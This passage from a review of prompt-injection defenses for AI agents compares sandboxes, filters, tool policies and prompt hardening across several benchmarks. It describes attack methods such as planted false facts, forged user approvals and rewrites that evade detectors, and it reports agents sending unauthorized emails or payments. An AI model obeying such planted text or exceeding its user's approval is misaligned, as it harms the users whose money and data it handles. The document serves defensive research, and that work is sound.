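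A sandbox still leaves some harmful actions possible. Anthropic warns that an agent with any network access can leak data it can read. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, also from Anthropic, acknowledges that sandboxes take work to maintain because each new capability needs configuring. In 41 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, a sandbox was a poor fit for the work. Some sandboxes blocked legitimate jobs such as running tests, and repeated offers to rerun commands outside the sandbox pushed users to turn it off.

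Zhong and colleagues propose moving most of the review to the end of the task. Their file system, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. The user reviews the changed files rather than a list of commands, and can reject the changes. The user must still give approval before the agent reads something sensitive, such as a password file, because nobody can undo a leak.

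In a test of YoloFS on 11 tasks where a command had a harmful side effect that wasn't obvious, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes remained separate for the user to reject, but the test didn't measure how often people would spot them. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as before, with fewer interruptions.

Neither a sandbox nor YoloFS can protect against a malicious payment, because the agent needs access to the payment service and software can't discard a completed transfer as it can a file change. A bill-paying agent could similarly prepare payments during the day and ask the user to review them together. This would make an extra transfer easier to notice, but a wrong account number would be no easier to spot.

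Designers must still choose which payments the agent asks about. Kodathala and colleagues simulated users who became more likely to approve with every prompt. Attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the agent never asked, 35% when it asked about everything, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. The last two rates are close, and their order could reverse under different assumptions about fatigue. But for someone who pays the same few suppliers every month, asking only about new payees would remove nearly all the routine prompts and keep the one for a changed account. That prompt would be most useful if it also showed the account the user paid last time.

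## What happens when the task or the agent changes

Progent, which limits the tools an agent may call, stopped most of the attacks in AgentDojo but very few in a later benchmark from Amazon. Sandwiching, which only repeats the user's request, did better there. How a defense ranks depends on what users ask for, what attackers want and the kind of agent.

### How much the request leaves open

Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by how much of the agent's behavior the request determines. A fully specified request, such as a change of address that includes the new address, names the action and all its details. A param-open request names the action but leaves details to outside content, as in "Pay the bill in this file." An action-open request leaves even the action to outside content, as when a user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address.

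These are the attack success rates on GPT-4o-mini, with the static rate before the adaptive one.

| Defense | Fully specified | Param-open | Action-open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3% / 32.3% | 63.9% / 60.5% | 87.5% / 79.2% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% / 17.3% | 0.0% / 31.1% | 0.0% / 54.2% |
| Protect AI | 3.1% / 3.9% | 8.8% / 18.5% | 12.5% / 45.8% |
| DataFilter | 4.7% / 20.5% | 16.4% / 38.2% | 16.7% / 54.2% |
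| Progent | 8.7% / 3.1% | 8.0% / 10.1% | 8.3% / 8.3% |
| DRIFT | 0.8% / 3.9% | 3.8% / 8.0% | 0.0% / 4.2% |
| ROPE | 4.7% / 3.1% | 7.1% / 4.6% | 8.3% / 8.3% |

With no defense, attacks succeeded more often the more the user's request left open. PIGuard stopped every static attack, so a static test of it would not have shown this pattern. Under adaptive attack, PIGuard let through about three times as many attacks on requests that left the action open as on fully specified ones. An agent that has to do whatever a list contains will treat each entry as a task, so planted text can pass as one more entry and contain no obvious command for a filter to detect.

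Progent and DRIFT don't show the same pattern. Ma and colleagues explain that for many action-open requests, the policy or plan only lets the agent read. This blocks the attacker's action, but it also prevents the agent from carrying out a genuine to-do list.

The action-open results come from only 24 cases, built on four user tasks. Three of those tasks are in the Slack setting and one is in the bank, so part of the difference may come from the setting. In the bank, the only setting with all three kinds of request, adaptive attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash agent succeeded 66.7% of the time on action-open requests (only six of nine cases), 23.2% on param-open ones and 13.9% on fully specified ones.

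AgentDyn, which has 114 action-open cases, partly confirms the pattern. Attacks on fully specified requests succeeded at most 25.4% of the time in its coding setting and 15.3% in its shopping setting, whatever the defense. On action-open requests, the rate reached 77.8% in both settings. In the third setting, everyday tasks, the kind of request made little difference, and attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded more than 66% of the time on all three kinds. Ma and colleagues suggest that the agent took similar steps whatever the user asked, and so encountered about as many injections with each kind of request.

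A user can therefore reduce the risk by giving more detail in the request. If the user includes the supplier's account number and the amount, paying the bill becomes a fully specified task, and the agent no longer needs the file to find out where to send the money.

### The same defenses on AgentDyn

Ma and colleagues ran most of the same defenses on both AgentDojo and AgentDyn. The results below are for GPT-4o-mini under adaptive attack.

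| Defense | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDojo: clean utility | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: clean utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 66.7% | 59.1% | 46.7% |
| PIGuard | 28.0% | 43.9% | 14.8% | 25.0% |
| Protect AI | 15.4% | 47.4% | 19.1% | 1.7% |
| DataFilter | 33.4% | 64.9% | 36.6% | 41.7% |
| Progent | 7.7% | 63.2% | 12.7% | 6.7% |
| DRIFT | 6.4% | 49.1% | 7.7% | 18.3% |
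| ROPE | 4.4% | 59.6% | 2.9% | 43.3% |

Protect AI's detector allowed fewer attacks than PIGuard on AgentDojo but more on AgentDyn. It also removed so much harmless text on AgentDyn that the agent completed only one of the 60 tasks. A developer who had seen only the AgentDojo results might have chosen Progent, but with Progent the agent completed only four of the AgentDyn tasks.

ROPE held up best on both benchmarks in this comparison, though it has the same lead author as AutoDojo. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it lowered clean utility on AgentDyn from 36.7% to 25.0%. Ma and colleagues left out CaMeL because it needs extensive policies written for each new setting.

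How much a defense helps also depends on the model behind the agent. On DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a stronger model than the five in AutoDojo's main tests, the static attack succeeded less than 10% of the time with no defense. Adding PIGuard cut clean utility from 89.5% to 54.4%, and adaptive attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time. With a strong agent, a filter has fewer hijackings to prevent, but it still makes the agent fail many tasks if it removes useful text.

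### Tampering with the task in progress

Zhang and colleagues at Amazon built a benchmark that tests only task tampering, which AgentDojo mostly leaves out. Their 90 cases involve an office assistant, a bot that maintains a software project, and an agent that settles disputes between buyers and sellers.

In one case, the user asks the agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to base the refund on the platform's order record. The record allows $899.99, but the buyer has planted text in the evidence to raise the refund to $1,074.99. The agent is supposed to read the evidence and issue a refund, so the only sign of a successful attack is the amount.

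In every case, the user either specifies the disputed decision or names the source that settles it, so the agent has the information it needs to get the answer right. For the bill, an equivalent request would be to pay the account listed in the user's own supplier records. Two annotators reviewed 111 draft cases, and the team revised or discarded those that failed the checks.

The researchers wrote several attacks for each case, all aimed at the same harmful result, and ran 1,433 attacks on each of five models: DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tested seven defenses. One, ARGUS, allows a call that changes something only if the user's request, or content that ARGUS hasn't flagged as suspicious, supports it.

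| Defense | Attack success | Change from no defense, in points (95% interval) | Clean utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | – | 95.3% |
| Spotlighting, with delimiters | 15.6% | −1.4 (−2.3 to −0.6) | 98.7% |
| Progent | 15.4% | −1.6 (−4.0 to +0.6) | 74.9% |
| Sandwiching | 10.4% | −6.6 (−8.3 to −5.1) | 98.5% |
| ARGUS | 9.8% | −7.2 (−9.8 to −4.8) | 78.9% |
| DRIFT in full | 7.0% | −10.1 (−13.2 to −7.0) | 88.9% |
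| DRIFT's filter alone | 6.6% | −10.4 (−13.3 to −7.8) | 98.0% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | −15.8 (−19.6 to −12.2) | 13.3% |

DRIFT's plan and checklist provided most of its protection in its developers' own AgentDojo tests, but here they added no protection and lowered clean utility by nine points. Sandwiching may have helped because each request names the source to trust, so repeating the request reminds the agent of it. Sandwiching still isn't a strong defense, since Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search beat it almost every time on three of their four models.

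#### Why limits on tools miss a wrong argument

For the disputed item, Progent's first policy has to allow refunds, but it can't include the $899.99 amount because nobody has looked up the order yet. A refund of $1,074.99 uses a permitted tool in the expected format. Progent can tighten the policy as the agent works, but the model that rewrites it may also read the buyer's evidence.

Zhang and colleagues examined the logs for GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to see how often the defenses blocked an agent's proposed call when it contained the attacker's value. Progent blocked 8 of 116 such calls, and the full version of DRIFT blocked 3 of 57. All 11 blocks came from checks on arguments, and none from checks on which tools the agent may use.

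In 38 of the 90 cases, the harm comes from something the agent writes, such as a false statement in an email, and policies generally leave such text unrestricted. In the other 52, the harm is usually in a field such as an amount or a recipient, but attacks still succeeded 16.5% of the time with Progent, compared with 15.5% with no defense.

With Progent, attack success against the office assistant fell from 14.8% to 6.4%, but the share of clean tasks the assistant completed also fell, from 92.1% to 43.6%. In the other two settings, agents with Progent still completed almost 90% of clean tasks, and attacks succeeded slightly more often than without it. The improvement in the office setting may therefore come mostly from the agent failing tasks before an attack could succeed.

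The same question arises for CaMeL, which completed only 60 of 450 clean runs. If attack success fell in proportion to the number of tasks completed, it would drop from 17.0% to about 2.4%, so lower task completion could account for most of the drop to the measured 1.3%. Zhang and colleagues wrote the policies for this test and required values such as amounts and recipients to come from trusted fields. CaMeL's low attack success rate is real, but the agent completes too few tasks to be useful for this work.

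#### False facts and false orders

Some attacks within a case tell the agent directly what to do. Others try to give it a false belief about the rule for deciding, the consequences of a choice, the available options, the meaning of a recorded value or the current facts. In the refund case, an attack might misstate the rule by claiming that policy adds the cost of a repair, or misstate the facts by claiming that the authorized total is higher than the record shows.

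| What the planted text targets | No defense | DRIFT's filter alone |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule for deciding | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The consequences | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The available options | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| The meaning of a recorded value | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The current facts | 18.6% | 12.1% |

With no defense, only false rules worked clearly better than direct orders; the uncertainty intervals for the other differences include zero. With DRIFT's filter, false facts and false meanings clearly worked better than direct orders. In the two models' logs, the filter completely removed 78% to 85% of the direct orders but only 26% to 34% of the false facts and meanings. A false account presented as ordinary payment details belongs to the group that is harder to filter, so a filter that catches an added transfer may still miss a changed payee.

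The agents were also less suspicious of false facts. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 explicitly considered and rejected an attack on its goal, it called the text manipulative 69.2% of the time. The rates were lowest for attacks on facts and meanings. When either model rejected planted text in its reasoning, it nearly always cited the source the user had named, which is another reason to state in the request which record is authoritative.

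#### What fixed attacks leave open

Zhang and colleagues did not optimize their main attacks against each defense. The attacker writes the text once, without knowing the user's exact request, and can't revise it after a failure. The researchers also rewrote their attacks to evade a separate detector, which cut its detection of false facts from 66.3% to 31.9%. But the rewritten attacks did no better against DRIFT's filter, where the success rate for false facts fell from 12.2% to 9.8%. Because the rewrites targeted a different detector, this is weak evidence that the filter would withstand attacks optimized against it.

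The average attack success rate also doesn't show how many cases an attacker could win with several attempts. Each case has up to 18 attacks that rely on a single kind of false belief. On the average model, at least one of these attacks succeeded in about 51 of the 90 cases with no defense, 34 with sandwiching and 32 with DRIFT's filter. By this measure, sandwiching does almost as well as the filter, even though its average attack success rate is more than 50% higher.

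These results also depend on how Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the runtime defenses for a single agent loop, and they note that the original systems might perform differently. They didn't test FIDES. They suggest that defenses should accept each important argument only from a source with the authority to set it. ROPE does something close to this, but their benchmark has no result for it.

### Agents that run commands

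A command-line agent can do nearly everything through one tool, typing commands to read files, edit code, install packages and contact servers. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 40 command-line tasks, with 56 attack scenarios ranging from leaking credentials to installing malicious packages. They planted the attacks in places such as files, file names and terminal output.

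With no defense, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. The true rate may be higher, because the judge missed 24 of the 60 attacks that human annotators counted as successful in a sample that included extra disputed cases.

Attacks on GPT-5 can succeed much more often when the task changes. In Gray Swan's public contest, GPT-5 took the harmful action in at most 3% of attempts, but in INFUSE fixed attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time. It still completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user who checked only whether the job was done would usually have found nothing wrong. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the model often treated planted instructions as necessary preparation and carried them out along with the requested work.

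#### Prompt hardening

To compare defenses, Nguyen and colleagues chose 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. With no defense, attacks on this subset succeeded 58.2% of the time, averaged over five models.

Prompt hardening lowered the rate to 14.3%. It encloses the user's task in brackets, tells the model to follow only the bracketed text, and repeats a short reminder after everything the agent reads. Delimiters with a similar reminder lowered the rate by 32.5 points, and paraphrasing outside text to remove its commanding tone lowered it by 16.3 points. Two safety classifiers built for chatbots, Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, left it at about 44%.

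With hardening, task completion rose by 42.4 points on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.6 on GPT-4o-mini but fell by 16.9 on Gemma 3 12B. For four of the five models, the researchers ran hardening on only seven of the ten tasks, so the averages with and without it don't cover exactly the same cases.

The drop from 58.2% to 14.3% is probably too large for that mismatch to explain. But nobody adapted these attacks to the hardened prompt, and prompt defenses with low attack success rates in static tests have failed adaptive tests before. The result supports hardening a command-line agent's prompt alongside other protections.

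#### Progent and CaMeL on a command line

Nguyen and colleagues also built versions of Progent and CaMeL for command-line agents and tested each on 200 task-attack pairs per model.

| Model | No defense | CaMeL-style version | Progent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% |
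| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% |

Neither version clearly reduced attack success on any model, and the only clear change was the increase with Progent on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the main tests, a spending cap had cut many of that model's runs short, making it look more robust than it was. If the cap also affected the 6.5% figure, part of the increase may be an artifact of the cap. Progent also reduced task completion by 64% to 75% on three of the four models where the researchers measured it.

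Nguyen and colleagues limit these conclusions to their own adaptations. Progent normally checks structured tool calls, but this agent writes free-form commands, so their version splits each command into parts and checks those against a list of permitted operations. Their CaMeL-style version keeps only a policy, based on the user's request, that checks where commands send or write data. It omits CaMeL's interpreter and separate reader, so the results aren't evidence about CaMeL's full design, in which planted text can't reach the planner.

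These results show that a policy written for tool calls is hard to transfer to a command line. A coding agent may need permission to edit a project's settings file, and an attacker may want it to change one line in that file. As with the refund, checking that the agent is allowed to use the tool does little to establish whether the change is right.

Training the model worked better in this test. Attacks succeeded 7.8% of the time on Meta SecAlign 70B, compared with 29.6% on the Llama model it came from. But these were also fixed attacks, and Nasr and colleagues' search had succeeded against Meta SecAlign 70B in 96% of AgentDojo scenarios.

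#### Moving an attack to another coding agent

The software that runs the model also matters. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack in which the attack had succeeded against their simple agent, and replayed them in Claude Code or Codex CLI, two commercial coding agents. The attack succeeded again in only 102 of them (22.4%).

The attacks were chosen because they had worked once, so some drop was likely in any rerun. The commercial agents also have more structured tools than a bare command line. The researchers ran 90 combinations with GPT-4o-mini in both products, and 22.2% succeeded in Claude Code and 17.8% in Codex CLI, a difference that could easily be chance. Nobody rewrote the attacks for the new software, so an attacker targeting one of these products could probably do better. Still, a success rate from one coding agent is a poor estimate for another,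 even if both use the same model.

### Turning ordinary benchmarks into attack tests

Agents improve faster than researchers can write new attack benchmarks by hand. Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line ability, reached its third version in July 2026 and its fourth in August. METAPI, the toolkit by Wang and colleagues, automatically adds attacks to such tests. It runs an agent on an ordinary task, finds outside text that the agent reads, chooses a harmful goal and searches for an injection that achieves it.

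Wang and colleagues tested MELON, CaMeL, DRIFT and Meta SecAlign on Terminal-Bench and on two benchmarks of everyday apps and customer service, and found that no defense was consistently both secure and useful. CaMeL's results depend on the security policy it runs with. Zhang and colleagues required trusted values for important arguments, while Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their multi-agent version with no policy at all, so their two tests of CaMeL measured different protections.

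An automatic system also needs a rule for what counts as an attack, and METAPI's rule resembles the authority test that Zhang and colleagues use. A supplier may set the amount of its own bill, so a higher amount on the bill is not an injection, but an unrelated email that causes the same change is. A benchmark without this rule could count a defense as broken when the agent correctly paid what the supplier asked.

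### Can an agent check what it reads?

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that every defense is limited by cases in which the agent has no way to find out whether a claim is true. For example, an email might say that a supplier has changed banks.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian start from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. It judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting, which cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and under what conditions it may pass. A patient's test results may go to their doctor but not to their employer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same test to an agent's actions. A reply to a client may be appropriate if the user approved it and inappropriate otherwise, even though the client's email and the agent's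 reply are the same in both cases.

An attacker can give an agent false context that, if it were true, would make the action they want appropriate. An agent will sometimes carry out an attack if it accepts unverified claims, and will sometimes refuse a legitimate request if it rejects them.

#### The proof

Consider two situations in which the agent sees exactly the same thing after making every check available to it. In one, the supplier really has changed banks. In the other, a fraudster wrote the notice. Let q be the probability that the agent pays the new account. Because the agent sees no difference, q must be the same in both situations:

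chance of paying the fraudster + chance of refusing the real supplier = q + (1 − q) = 1

An agent that pays 10% of the time refuses the real supplier 90% of the time. Neither better training nor a policy enforced by code can change this. The proof also applies to a human clerk with the same information.

This doesn't mean that every choice of q is equally good. Suppose, with invented figures, that paying a fraudster loses $5,000 and delaying a genuine payment costs $50. If s is the share of such notices that are false, paying is worthwhile on average only when

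s × 5,000 < (1 − s) × 50

which requires s to be below about 1%. For a payment, refusing or asking is usually the sensible error. For an agent that only sorts newsletters, acting on the claim may be.

The agent can also look for more evidence. If the user calls the supplier on a number they already have, the two situations no longer look the same, and the proof doesn't apply. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem doesn't establish that such pairs always exist. Whether they do depends on which checks an agent has in a particular job. They predict that unresolvable cases will become more common as agents work with less supervision, but their proof doesn't show this.

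#### What the experiments add

The researchers tested an email assistant that was only supposed to read and summarize emails. An attacking model knew the assistant's system prompt and could revise its emails up to 15 times in each of three searches per scenario. When the assistant ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attacker made it send an unauthorized email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the unrevised emails. Without further changes, the final emails also worked on other models, with success rates ranging from 63.3% on GPT-5.4 to 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

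These results are strong evidence that current models are easily misled about context, but weaker evidence that the problem has no solution. The most common successful trick was to forge an earlier message from the user, which ordinary software can detect because it has a record of which messages the user sent. A system that tracks the source of each piece of text would treat an approval quoted inside an email as the sender's text. It would also reject a genuine approval forwarded by a colleague unless it could check the original, so some of the trade-off remains.

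Attacks that relied on persuasion instead of forged approval are closer to the theoretical problem. They rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They succeeded 79.0% of the time on GPT-5.2, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat that result as illustrative because the attacking model often forged approvals against its instructions.

Another test used emails that contained no typical injection wording. Two versions of PromptGuard could barely distinguish emails that claimed false authority from neutral ones, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. However, the detectors saw only the email, and no one can tell from an email alone what its recipient has authorized. Meta SecAlign's result is more troubling. When asked only to read, it replied to 88.2% of the emails that claimed authority, compared with 54.0% for the Llama model it came from.

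Agents made similar mistakes without an attacker. In one test, a colleague's email contained two requests. The agent was allowed to carry out one, but the user had not approved the other, which was to write to an outside contact. GPT-5.2 wrote to the contact in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Much of this failure therefore came from unclear user instructions, which a user can fix.

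Zhang and colleagues excluded unverifiable cases from their benchmark, and attacks still succeeded 17.0% of the time with no defense. In the successful attacks, the agent could have found the right answer in a source the user had named. Developers can therefore reduce current attack success rates a good deal before reaching the limit that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe.

In the bill example, the limit applies mainly to new suppliers and changed accounts. If the only evidence for an account is a file that strangers can edit, neither a better model nor a stricter policy can show whether the account is genuine, so someone has to ask the supplier.
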